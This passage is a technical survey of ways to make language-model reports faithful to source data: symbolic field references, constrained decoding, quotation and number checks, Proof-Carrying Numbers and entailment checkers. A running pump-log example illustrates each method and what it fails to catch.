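A model can also refer to a value from inside its own sentence. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, call this approach SymGen. The model receives data with named fields, and wherever a value belongs, it writes the field's name in double braces. For the pump log, it might write:

`At {{A1.time}} the pressure was {{A1.pressure}} bar.`

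A program replaces the names with the values, which gives "At 02:10 the pressure was 6.2 bar." The model can also write a formula, such as the sum of two scores, in place of a name, and the program calculates the result. This covers derived facts, though the model could choose the wrong formula.

If a field doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined" instead of a value. If it can't process the text at all, it withholds the whole text. SymGen therefore withholds the value when a reference is invalid, but it still prints one when the model refers to the wrong field.

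The researchers measured how often that happens in summaries of 20 basketball games. They judged 99.77% of GPT-3.5's references correct and 99.52% of GPT-4's. If errors are independent, a text with 20 references would contain at least one wrong one 4.5% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 9.2% of the time with GPT-4. For comparison, they also used a program that searched the finished text for values from the data and linked each one to a field. Only 35% to 46% of its links were correct, probably because different fields often have the same value.

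Visible references made summaries faster to check, but people found errors equally often with and without them. In a study with 60 participants, some summaries contained a planted error, a reference to the wrong field, whose value differed from the correct one by at most 2. When participants could point at a number to see where it came from, they needed 20% less time to decide whether the summary was correct.

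Placeholders can also make the text worse, especially with weaker models. For short biographies, text written with placeholders was mostly as good as ordinary text, or better, by the researchers' measures. For basketball games, which have far more fields, it was usually further from the reference summaries than ordinary text was. On 32 questions about companies' finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote freely and 21 with placeholders, while GPT-4's number fell only from 30 to 28. Placeholders probably reduce quality less with newer models.

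Placeholders should also stop a model from replacing a source value with one it remembers from training. Torroba Hennigen's team tested this with obituaries of 167 famous scientists and of versions of those scientists with false details. They then had GPT-3.5 answer questions from each obituary and compared its answers with the source data. With no examples in the prompt, 71.8% matched when the obituaries had placeholders and 69.1% when they didn't. With two examples, the figures were 78.6% and 79.3%, so placeholders made little difference. Facts missing from an obituary counted as wrong, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

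SymGen also doesn't stop the model from typing a number directly. A developer could add a program that rejects any draft with a digit outside a placeholder, and a separate rule to catch numbers written as words.

### Classifying the evidence in code

A model can misinterpret a correct number. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (Dutta, Obusan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in genetics. ARGUS assesses whether a one-letter change in DNA affects the binding of transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and regulate genes. A prediction model estimates the probability that a protein binds to the original DNA and the probability that it binds to the variant.

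In an early prototype, the language model Qwen 2.5 7B interpreted these estimates. For a variant linked to cancer risk, it reported that the protein SP1 had "a gain in binding with log_odds_ratio of 3.02". The estimated probabilities were 0.007 for the original and 0.0009 for the variant. Calculated from these rounded probabilities, the logarithm of the odds ratio in base 2 is close to the reported figure:

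$$\log_2 \frac{0.007/0.993}{0.0009/0.9991} \approx 2.97$$

The ratio is large only because both probabilities are tiny and one is about eight times the other. According to the estimates, SP1 almost certainly binds to neither version, so the variant did not gain binding. The variant had the lower probability, so the direction was also wrong. A program that only checked the 3.02 against the data would have missed both errors.

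ARGUS now uses a program to classify each pair of probabilities, with 0.5 as the threshold for binding.

| Probabilities for the two versions | Label |
|---|---|
| One at or above 0.5, the other below | Gain or loss of binding |
| Both at or above 0.5, with a clear difference | Binding strengthened or weakened |
| Both at or above 0.5, with a negligible difference | Binding retained |
| Both below 0.5 | No confident binding |

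SP1 gets the label "no confident binding" because 0.007 and 0.0009 are both below 0.5, however large the ratio between them. People choose the threshold, as with the engineers' rule about two mentions of weeping, and the label is then a derived fact.

Another program compares each prediction with up to three databases and assigns a verdict. Only direct experimental evidence can fully confirm or contradict a prediction. For the protein KLF6, the estimated probability of binding rose from 0.596 to 0.915 with the variant. The experimental database had no result for this variant, and the other two databases disagreed with each other, so ARGUS abstained. A language model then writes the report from the labels, the verdicts and a flag indicating whether it may claim experimental support.

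Dutta and colleagues tested only five predictions at two places in the genome. In one case, data from 15 experiments indicated a difference in binding that the prediction model had missed. ARGUS abstained in the other four. An optional version that lets Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose which database to query next reached the same five verdicts with 9 queries instead of 13. The researchers argue that prompts can't enforce this kind of boundary, but they ran no controlled comparison with a prompt-only system and didn't measure how much ARGUS reduces hallucinations.

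The SP1 results also illustrate that the program can label the numbers it receives consistently but can't check whether they are right. The two SP1 probabilities at the same variant were 0.007 and 0.0009 in the prototype, but both are 0.9995 in the final tests. The paper doesn't explain the change.

The written report has less protection than the verdicts. The language model receives the flag in its prompt, so the rule against claiming experimental support in the prose is an instruction that the software does not enforce. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the prose may contain errors, and they have not yet evaluated it.

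### What the method costs

In all these designs, somebody has to decide in advance what the program will copy, and the right choice isn't always obvious. Microsoft's registry has the model extract identifiers from free-text descriptions, on the grounds that such fields have no single correct value in the input. But if an operator types "pump 3 seal weeping", "pump 3" is a source fact inside a remark. A model that writes the identifier itself could write "pump 8". The developer could instead ask the model for the identifier's position and have a program copy the text from there. The only error the model could then make is to choose the wrong words, for example if a remark mentions two pumps.

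The prose tends to become stiffer as the program supplies more of it. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that carefully handmade templates can strictly prevent hallucinations, but they take a lot of work, suit only one domain and can sound robotic. A model can write more natural templates, but it can also introduce errors through them, as it did in the answer about the aneurysm. Quoted sentences keep their original wording and pronouns, so they often fit together poorly, and smoothing them out means letting a model rewrite them.

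The method is hardest to apply to free text. A program can copy "seal weeping" but not "the seal was leaking slowly", because those words aren't in the log. The model has to write any paraphrase or summary. For a 40-page inspection report, the reader gets either a long series of quotations or a summary whose accuracy no lookup can guarantee. The pump log is much easier, because its times, pressures and grades are in separate fields and the operator's remarks are short enough to quote in full.

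## Restricting the words a model can generate

A program can copy a logged pressure into a report, but some designs still have the model write the value or quotation itself. Constrained decoding limits what the model can write in those places as it generates the text, so a disallowed value never reaches the draft.

### One step on the pump log

Before the model picks each token, a program works out the set $A$ of tokens that would keep the output legal. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, the new probability is

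$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A$$

Suppose the model has to fill in the pressure for 02:10, and the field may hold only 6.2 or 5.1, the two pressures in the log. The first token must then be "6" or "5". (The model's probabilities are made up.)

| First token | Model's probability | Legal? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 0.45 | yes | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 |
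| "5" | 0.15 | yes | 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 |
| "7" | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| Any other | 0.10 | no | 0 |

If the model picks "6", the only allowed next token is the decimal point, and after that "2". The program uses a state to record how far the output has got. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) describes a loop in which the program blocks every token that has no path out of the current state, lets the model choose from the rest, and moves to the next state. Blocking a token, often called masking, means setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.

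The model can no longer write 7.1. But a quarter of the time it will write 5.1, which is the pressure for 05:15.

The result is worse for the 03:40 pressure, which is missing from the log. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a token that begins "not recorded", 0.03 to "6" and 0.01 to "5". The rule allows only the last two, so the model reports 6.2 three quarters of the time and 5.1 otherwise, even though it gave the correct answer by far the highest probability. The developer can prevent this by adding "not recorded" to the allowed values. That answer would then get about 96% of the probability.

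### Form, value and wording

How much masking guarantees depends on the rule behind it.

| Rule | What it guarantees | A legal but wrong output for 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar or schema, such as "pressure must be a number" | The output has the right form | 7.1 bar |
| A closed list of the values in the log | The value occurs somewhere in the log | 5.1 bar |
| An index of the log's text | The quoted words occur in the log | The remark "restarted" |

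A schema lists the fields that structured data must have and each field's type. A grammar can describe other formats too, such as a database query. Neither needs to contain anything from the source record.

For a closed list, the program can store the allowed values as a prefix tree, in which values with the same beginning share a branch. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) uses one to stop a recommendation model from generating identifiers for items that don't exist. A developer can also make the list depend on the entry. Once the program has matched a field to A1, the only allowed pressure is 6.2, so the program can copy the value instead of having the model generate it.

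A list becomes impractical when the model may quote any stretch of a long document. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) instead uses an FM-index, a compressed index of a text collection that quickly returns every token that follows a given string. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) masks every continuation that the index doesn't contain, and lookup time doesn't grow with the size of the collection. In the pump log, only "weeping" follows "seal", so the model can't generate "seal replaced" as a quotation from the log.

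The mask normally applies only inside quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a system that allows any token while the model is writing its claim and switches the mask on when a special marker opens the quotation. As with other citations, the quotation can therefore be real without supporting the claim. It can also leave out important words. If a manual contains "do not run the pump above 6 bar", the mask allows the quotation "run the pump above 6 bar".

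### Exact words from the wrong place

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) measured how often quotations generated under masking are the right ones. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered questions from three collections and followed each claim with a document identifier and a quotation. In one version, a prompt asked for verbatim quotations, and in another, masking enforced the format and restricted each quotation to the text of the documents. If the model got stuck, the software restarted it at a higher temperature, up to three times.

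The researchers scored the overlap between the quoted words and the passages marked as evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Masking raised the score in five of the six combinations of model and collection. The largest gain was for Qwen on general questions, from 12.8 to 55.1. For Gemma on biomedical questions, the score fell from 28.8 to 20.8. No score with masking was above 55.1, so even when every quoted word came from the documents, much of the quoted text was not the evidence a reader needed. In all six combinations, the models did better, though sometimes only slightly, when they wrote freely and a program then replaced each inexact quotation with the most similar passage.

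Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *When Copying Is Hard*, requiring models to reproduce a requested passage character for character. The test used passages from contracts, scientific articles and program code, as well as random strings that resembled security keys. Models sometimes made small errors, such as writing "Ipv" where the key had "IPv". They also stopped too early or kept copying past the end.

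Across three small open-weight models, an average of 51.9% of outputs were exact without masking, and 51.6% were exact with a mask that allowed only continuations found in the source. On code, masking raised the rate from 76.9% to 89.4%. On contracts, the rate fell from 13.7% to zero because the clauses had to appear inside JSON and the mask interfered with the surrounding format. The mask also doesn't indicate where the requested passage begins and ends, since the sentence after it is also in the source. The paper's own method, CopyGen, adds a small trained component that determines when to start and stop copying. CopyGen raised the average to 70.3%.

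Larger models make such errors too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three commercial or large models compared, reproduced only 56.0% of the contract clauses exactly.

### A schema credited with exact quotations

*Verbatim Citation Retrieval from Unstructured Documents Using Two-phase LLM Prompting* (2025), published on a site for technical disclosures, confuses the first kind of guarantee with the third. In the first phase of its method, a language model finds the sections of a document that are likely to be relevant to a question and writes an analysis of them. In the second, a model receives the document, the question and the analysis, and is instructed to extract verbatim citations. A tool schema sets the format of its reply.

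According to the abstract, this ensures that the citations are exact and "in no way modified by the LLM". But a schema of this kind can only require, for example, a field named "quote" that contains text. The model still writes that text, and the schema allows "the seal was replaced" just as it allows "seal weeping". The instruction to copy exactly is a requested boundary, and the schema only makes the result look more official. The method is intended for fields including law, medicine and insurance, where the errors that Zhang, Gao and colleagues found in copied contracts would matter most.

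To provide the guarantee claimed in the abstract, a developer would have to restrict the field to text found in an index of the document, have a program copy the passage, or check the finished quotation against the document.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking works on one token at a time, so the model can start a value it won't be allowed to finish. Suppose that for the 02:10 pressure the model would write 5.9 in 60% of cases, 6.2 in 39% and 5.1 in 1%. The log doesn't contain 5.9. If the software discarded illegal answers and retried until it got a legal one, it would get 6.2 in 97.5% of cases, since 39 of every 40 legal answers are 6.2.

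Masking produces 5.1 in 61% of cases. The mask allows "5" as the first token, and the model starts with it 61% of the time, mostly in cases where it would have written 5.9 without the mask. After "5.", the mask allows only "1".

The general formula follows from multiplying the steps together. Let $Z_i$ be the total probability that the model gives to the legal tokens at step $i$. A complete legal output $s$ with $n$ tokens then has the probability

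$$P_{\text{masked}}(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

For 6.2, every $Z_i$ is 1 and the probability stays at 0.39. For 5.1, the last $Z_i$ is $0.01/0.61$, and dividing by it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.61. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the same result as a ratio between two legal outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 17 strings are legal and equally likely, but masking produces one of them half the time.

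Rejection sampling, which means asking again until the answer is legal, avoids the distortion, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no limit on how many attempts it may take. Özgü and colleagues tested an intermediate method that learns from repeated samples, and it ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking. Their own method, SHIM, trains a small model once for each grammar to estimate how likely the language model is to reach a legal ending after each possible token, then adjusts the probabilities accordingly. This brought the output four to five times closer to the undistorted distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and took at most 25% longer than masking. The tests used database queries and logical formulas. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself while the mask is on.

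These corrections restore the model's own preferences among legal outputs, so they help with facts only if those preferences are good.

### Does masking make answers worse?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use the formula to argue that masking is harmless if the correct answer is legal and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. No $Z_i$ can be greater than 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability of the correct answer. The argument fails for the 03:40 pressure when "not recorded" isn't on the list, because the correct answer then has a probability of zero.

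The argument is sound, but it covers only correct answers, not what happens to the wrong ones. In the example above, 6.2 keeps its 39%, but the 60% that would have been 5.9 becomes 5.1. Masking makes this error much harder to find, although it doesn't make the model less accurate. A simple search of the log would have shown that 5.9 was invented, but 5.1 is in the log and looks right.

Requiring a format can also affect the reasoning that leads to an answer. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had models answer mathematics, science and logic questions in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For six open-weight models, merely asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The models had to fit their reasoning into the format as well, so Nguyen's condition that the reasoning stays the same did not hold.

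Most of the loss disappeared when the models answered freely first and formatted the answer in a second request. This was significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse in 2. Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or beat free generation when both used the same prompt and expected format. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names. For the pump report, these results suggest letting the model work through the log in ordinary text and applying the mask only to the fields at the end.

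Newer commercial models may not need this. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked them to use a particular format. But when a mask enforced an XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points. It filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which is valid XML. The empty sections in Microsoft's first shift-log summaries were valid in the same way. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of a similar result, "wrong answer, valid schema", in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

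Masked models can also get stuck repeating themselves. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports endless repetition in its own system and says the same happens with JSON schemas, more often with smaller models.

### What developers can use

Masking software may not support every feature of a schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests six such programs on schemas from real software. It distinguishes the schemas a program accepts from those its output complies with, since a program can accept a rule and then fail to enforce it. Lee and colleagues used fairly simple formats, yet some outputs were still invalid with masking. The share of valid outputs rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, and LaTeX reached only 81.4%. Some of the remaining failures may be replies cut off by the length limit.

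Speed is less of a problem. In the copying tests by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, masking slowed generation by 8% to 9% on contracts, articles and code.

Access is a bigger one. With an open-weight model, the developer controls every step of generation and can apply any mask. Companies that sell access to their models offer much less, according to an article that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter *Asimov's Addendum*. Most offer structured output, but typically only for JSON. The article also describes two other controls:

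- **Token probabilities** show how close the model came to writing something else. Google returns the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never offered them.
- **Prefilling** lets the developer write the beginning of the model's reply. Anthropic withdrew it with its Claude 4.6 models.

Lee and colleagues could apply XML, Markdown and LaTeX grammars to OpenAI's models, but only JSON schemas to models from Anthropic and xAI.

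A JSON schema is still enough for a closed list, because it can specify the legal values of a field. A developer could list the log's pressures this way, and even its three remarks, so that the model could only choose among exact quotations. A long manual would make the list too large, and the developer would need either an open-weight model with an index or a program that copies passages by reference.

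### Training a model to quote

Training can make exact quotation more likely without blocking any words. *Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called Quote-Tuning. A model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that occur in Wikipedia. The program then pairs answers of similar length where one scores clearly higher than the other, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-scoring one.

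In continuing the openings of Wikipedia articles, Llama 2 7B's average score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. On questions from Google users, the chat version's score rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Telling the chat version to use only information attributable to Wikipedia, without any training, raised its score to just 36.2%.

But a score of 59.2% means that about two fifths of the sequences still don't occur in Wikipedia. The model quotes from memory of its training text, so the result doesn't show how well it would quote a log in its prompt. The score also doesn't distinguish many short fragments from one long quotation, or measure whether a quotation is relevant. Like an instruction in the prompt, the method makes invented quotations less likely but doesn't prevent them.

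Masking can't choose what to copy, and training seems better suited to that. The three small models reproduced 13.7% of contract clauses exactly without the mask and none with it. After further training on such tasks, they reproduced 95.0%. About one clause in 20 still had an error, and clauses with errors look the same as correct ones.

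## Checking claims before they are shown

A reader can easily miss an error in a copied contract clause, but a program that has the contract can find it by comparing the two texts. The program can do this once the draft is finished, before anyone reads it. The check's guarantees depend on how precisely the developer can define a match.

### Looking up a quotation

Suppose the draft has the words "seal weeping" in quotation marks. The program searches the log for that exact text. If it doesn't find it, the program can withhold the sentence or remove the quotation marks. Removing them means the words are no longer presented as a quotation from the operator.

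A strict comparison of characters rejects many accurate quotations, because documents contain curly quotation marks, line breaks and reference numbers that models tend to tidy up. Developers therefore usually have the program normalise both texts first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a check of this kind for answers to clinical questions. It ignores capitalisation, treats all styles of dash and quotation mark as equal, and removes extra spaces, bullets and reference markers. It then looks for the quotation in the section of the guideline that the model cited.

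The researchers tested 14 models on 222 questions about four guidelines. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, nearly all of them without normalising. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 44.8% matched exactly and another 23.9% matched only after normalising, so a strict comparison would have rejected many harmless quotations.

The check also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if its pieces occur in the section in the right order. It ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer ones remain. This rule is riskier. If the pump's manual contains the sentence "the pump must not be restarted while the seal is weeping", the quotation "the pump must … be restarted while the seal is weeping" would pass, even though it reverses the instruction. A short invented piece between two ellipses, such as "9 bar", would also pass, because the program never looks for it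 in the section. No model had more than 7.3% of its quotations accepted this way, so most developers could drop the rule and lose few quotations.

### What loose matching lets through

Some programs accept a quotation that is merely similar to the source. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether a research paper's ideas are new, aligns the words of a quotation with those of the source and computes

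$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching words and $T$ is the number of words in both texts together. The system accepts a quotation if a confidence score exceeds 0.6. The table applies the formula to two sentences from the imaginary manual.

| In the manual | In the draft | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "do not restart the pump while the seal is weeping" | "do restart the pump while the seal is weeping" | 18/19 = 0.95 |
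| "replace the seal after 8000 hours of running" | "replace the seal after 800 hours of running" | 14/16 = 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.6 on this ratio, both errors would easily pass, and so would a ten-word quotation with three wrong words. A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because one wrong word lowers the ratio less in a longer quotation. One changed word in 40 still gives a ratio of 0.975.

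*'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's fiction, checks quotations by searching the King James Bible for four-word fragments. The result of such a check depends on how many fragments must match. The draft without "not" passes if one match is enough, because the manual contains "restart the pump while". It fails if every run of four consecutive words has to match, because the manual doesn't contain "do restart the pump".

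*The Deterministic Layer Under the LLM*, legal software company Vaquill's account of its own product, describes both kinds of matching. In ordinary answers, the software keeps a passage's quotation formatting if the passage matches the source literally or has "high fuzzy overlap" with it, and otherwise prints it as normal text. The check is stricter for tables of extracted facts, since a cell has no room for caveats. The quoted words must occur in the cited passage after normalising, and if no quotation in a cell passes, the software changes the cell to "not found".

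Fuzzy matching is safer when the program uses it to find the passage the model probably meant and then prints that passage's own words, as in the tests by Yeginbergen and colleagues. The program might still pick the wrong passage, but it can't print "800 hours" if the manual has only "8000".

Even a strict quotation check does not test whether the quotation supports the sentence next to it. In the clinical study, 98.0% of Opus 5's claims came with at least one verified quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims (about 43% in two repeat runs). One claim was that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without giving a starting date. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Most of the support missing from Opus 5's quotations was in the sections it had read. When a second model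 searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The judgments of support also came from a model, though they closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

### Looking for a number in the right place

Numbers are short, so a wrong one can easily appear somewhere in the source by chance. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) measured this effect with FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. People had already labelled 2,400 model answers to its questions. Of the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, 31.2% were wrong. Tesseract's program flagged any answer whose figure it couldn't find in the source.

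The program caught 3.6% of the wrong answers when it searched the whole filing and 57.4% when it searched only the page with the relevant evidence. The median filing contained 1,270 different numbers and the median evidence page contained 69, which explains most of the difference. But the benchmark supplied the right page. A working system would have to use the page that the model cited or that a search returned, and it might catch fewer errors.

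More than half of the flagged answers were correct. Many questions called for a derived figure, such as an average over several years, that a filing doesn't print. Tesseract tried excusing any figure that the program could calculate from the cited numbers, but this excused 629 of the 638 flagged answers and made the check useless. Of the excused answers, 45.8% were wrong, compared with two of the remaining nine (22.2%). The 69 numbers on a typical page form 2,346 pairs, each with a sum, a difference and a ratio, so some pair will match almost any figure.

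A derived fact is much easier to check when the model states the calculation. When the program found incorrect arithmetic in an answer, the answer was wrong 91% of the time, but the program found such errors in only 1.4% of answers.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A program doesn't have to guess where a number came from if the model attaches the number to a particular source value. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a system that works this way. The software first turns the source into a set of *claims*, which here means records of single values. The claim for the first pressure in the pump log could be

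$$c = \langle \text{A1p},\ \text{pressure},\ \text{pump 3},\ \text{02:10},\ 6.2,\ \text{bar},\ m \rangle$$

where A1p is an identifier and $m$ holds details such as the version of the log. The model receives the claims and writes each number as a *claim-bound token*, which consists of the number and the identifier of a claim. A number without an identifier is *bare*.

A verifier then compares the written value $\hat v$ with the claim's value $v^*$, under a policy that the developer or the data's owner has chosen. For example, the model might write "about 6 bar" and attach A1p.

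| Policy | Condition | "about 6 bar" against 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | $\hat v = v^*$ | Fails |
| Rounding to $d$ decimals | $\text{round}_d(\hat v) = \text{round}_d(v^*)$ | Passes for $d=0$, fails for $d=1$ |
| Tolerance | $\lvert \hat v - v^* \rvert \le \max(\delta, \rho \lvert v^* \rvert)$, with a word such as "about" | Passes if $\rho$ is 5%, which allows a difference of 0.31 |

Without the word "about", "6 bar" would fail under the tolerance policy but could still pass under the rounding policy. Another policy accepts different ways of writing a scale, such as "6.2 thousand" for 6,200.

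The rounding formula mistakenly rounds both values. With $d=0$, the verifier would also accept "6.4 bar" or "5.8 bar", which both round to 6 but are not correct roundings of 6.2. A developer can fix this by requiring $\hat v = \text{round}_d(v^*)$, which only 6 satisfies.

Requiring a number to match the data exactly can be too strict. In Solatorio's demonstration, the data gave the Philippines' economic growth as 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the software displayed a warning. The developer can see the reason for the warning and change the policy. A language model used as a checker also treats rounding in some particular way, but that policy isn't written down. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 rejected claims with rounded numbers until the researchers changed its prompt.

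In PCN, the verified mark comes from the renderer, the program that displays the model's output. If the mark were part of the model's text, the model could put one next to an invented figure such as 7.1. Solatorio's sample code deletes any marks already in the text before adding its own.

Solatorio proves several properties of the design. Let $C$ be the set of claims, $\Pi$ the policy, and $R(t,c;\Pi)=1$ the statement that token $t$ matches claim $c$ under that policy. Soundness means that

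$$t \text{ has the verified mark} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{some } c \in C \text{ has } R(t,c;\Pi)=1$$

The check fails closed, so a number stays unverified if it has no identifier, if its identifier belongs to no claim, or if it fails the policy. Loosening the policy can add verified marks but cannot remove any.

The proofs are short because the verifier follows these rules by construction. They assume that the code has no bugs and that the renderer ignores marks the model types. The mark is meaningful to a reader only if the claims also match the log and the policy is sensible. Soundness doesn't cover the words around the number, so the model could write "at 02:10 the pressure was 5.1 bar", attach the claim for 05:15, and the 5.1 would still be marked. The interface could show the claim's details next to the number so that an attentive reader would see the right time.

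PCN fails closed by withholding the mark, but an unmarked 7.1 still appears in the report, so the protection depends partly on how readers interpret the marks. "95 minutes" would also be unmarked, even though it is correct, because PCN doesn't yet cover derived facts. How many numbers get a mark also depends on how reliably the model attaches identifiers. Solatorio mentions encouraging early experiments but gives no figures. Developers can measure this themselves with the JavaScript and Python packages in the World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository.

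### Certificates for the surrounding computations

Many checks combine a model's judgements with ordinary computation, and a developer can at least prove that the computation is right. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) does this with Lean 4, a programming language that uses a small trusted program to check mathematical proofs. Each certificate contains a proof that anyone with Lean can check without access to the model.

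One type of certificate concerns whether the evidence supports an answer. Models split the answer into claims and score how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim. Code then uses these scores to classify each claim as supported, contradicted, contested (some passages support it and others contradict it) or unknown. The system shows the answer only if a large enough share of the claims is supported and a small enough share is contradicted or contested. The certificate proves that the code applied these rules correctly to the scores. Koomullil notes that no proof can remove the assumptions that the split and the scores are correct.

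Suppose a pump report has 20 claims of equal weight. The log supports 19 of them but neither supports nor contradicts the other, "the seal was replaced". If the system requires support for 90% of the claims, it would show the whole report, and its certificate would be valid.

In a test with questions from the benchmark HotpotQA, the check caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler check based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6% to catch them all. Koomullil's check is designed to catch contradictions, so the test doesn't show how it handles additions like the new seal.

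### Gates that measure consistency

Other checks don't compare the answer with the source at all, or do so only roughly. They rely on the idea that a model answers more consistently when it has good evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines three signals, each between 0 and 1:

- $A$ is self-consistency. The software requests three replies to the same question, and $A$ is the share that agree with the majority.
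- $P$ is stability under paraphrase. The software rewords the question, and $P$ is the overlap between the words of the old and new replies.
- $C$ is citation coverage, the share of the reply's content words that occur in the supplied text. Without any text, $C$ is 0.

The score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{A+P+C}{3}$$

and the software blocks the reply if $S$ is above 0.55. A reply therefore needs $A+P+C$ to be at least 1.35.

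Hintsanen compared this gate with an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, using three older OpenAI models. The main test had 50 questions, ten of each type: answerable from the text, with conflicting sources, with no answer in the text, with a related text that lacked the answer, and unanswerable with a demand for a confident answer. A stress test had 100 questions with no text, and any answer counted as a fabrication, even a true one from the model's memory. The table gives the fabrication rates.

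| Test | Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions | GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| 100 without text | GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| | GPT-3.5-turbo | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction prevented every fabrication by the two newer models, but it also made each of them decline one of the ten answerable questions. The gate was most useful for GPT-3.5-turbo in the stress test, where the instruction failed 38 times. That test suits the gate because $C$ is always 0, so the other two signals have to reach 1.35 by themselves. In the main test, adding the gate to the instruction prevented one fabrication in 50 for GPT-3.5-turbo and none for the others. GPT-4o mini fabricated twice with both safeguards, which is unexpected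 because the combination blocks whatever either one blocks. This probably happened because the models' replies vary from run to run.

On questions with conflicting sources, the gate alone let fabrications through in 70% of cases for both GPT-4o models. The models picked one source and stuck to it. In these cases $A$ was at least 0.67, $P$ at least 0.46 and $C$ at least 0.26, and even those minimum values give $S \approx 0.54$, just under the threshold.

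The formula makes such failures unavoidable. If a model gives the same answer every time, $A$ and $P$ are both 1, and

$$S = \frac{1-C}{3} \le \frac{1}{3}$$

The gate then shows the answer even if none of its words occur in the source. A model that always replies "the seal was replaced" would pass easily, even if the log contains no record of a replacement. The gate is ordinary software and applies its rule without exception, but the rule only requires a minimum level of consistency from the model and doesn't check its answers against the log.

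It also takes a lot of computation, since using both safeguards requires about 22 requests to the model for each question. At a temperature of zero, the three replies would probably be identical, which would make $A$ useless.

### Trained entailment checkers

Paraphrases and events need a check on meaning. An entailment checker is a model that judges whether a document supports a claim. Developers can prompt a general language model to do this or train a smaller one. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a compact trained checker. The prompt that produced its training data specifies a few steps of reasoning, based only on the document, followed by "YES" or "NO".

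LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranks checkers on this task using 11 sets of human-labelled claims. It scores them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepted every claim would score 50%.

The best score in November 2026 was 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report it in *GauntletScore* for both their own system, which combines three models, and the leading single model, nimble-v4-max. The next four systems scored within about a point of these two. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They keep its code and the names of its component models secret, but they have published every prediction so that others can recompute the score.

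| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Its first model alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Its second model alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |

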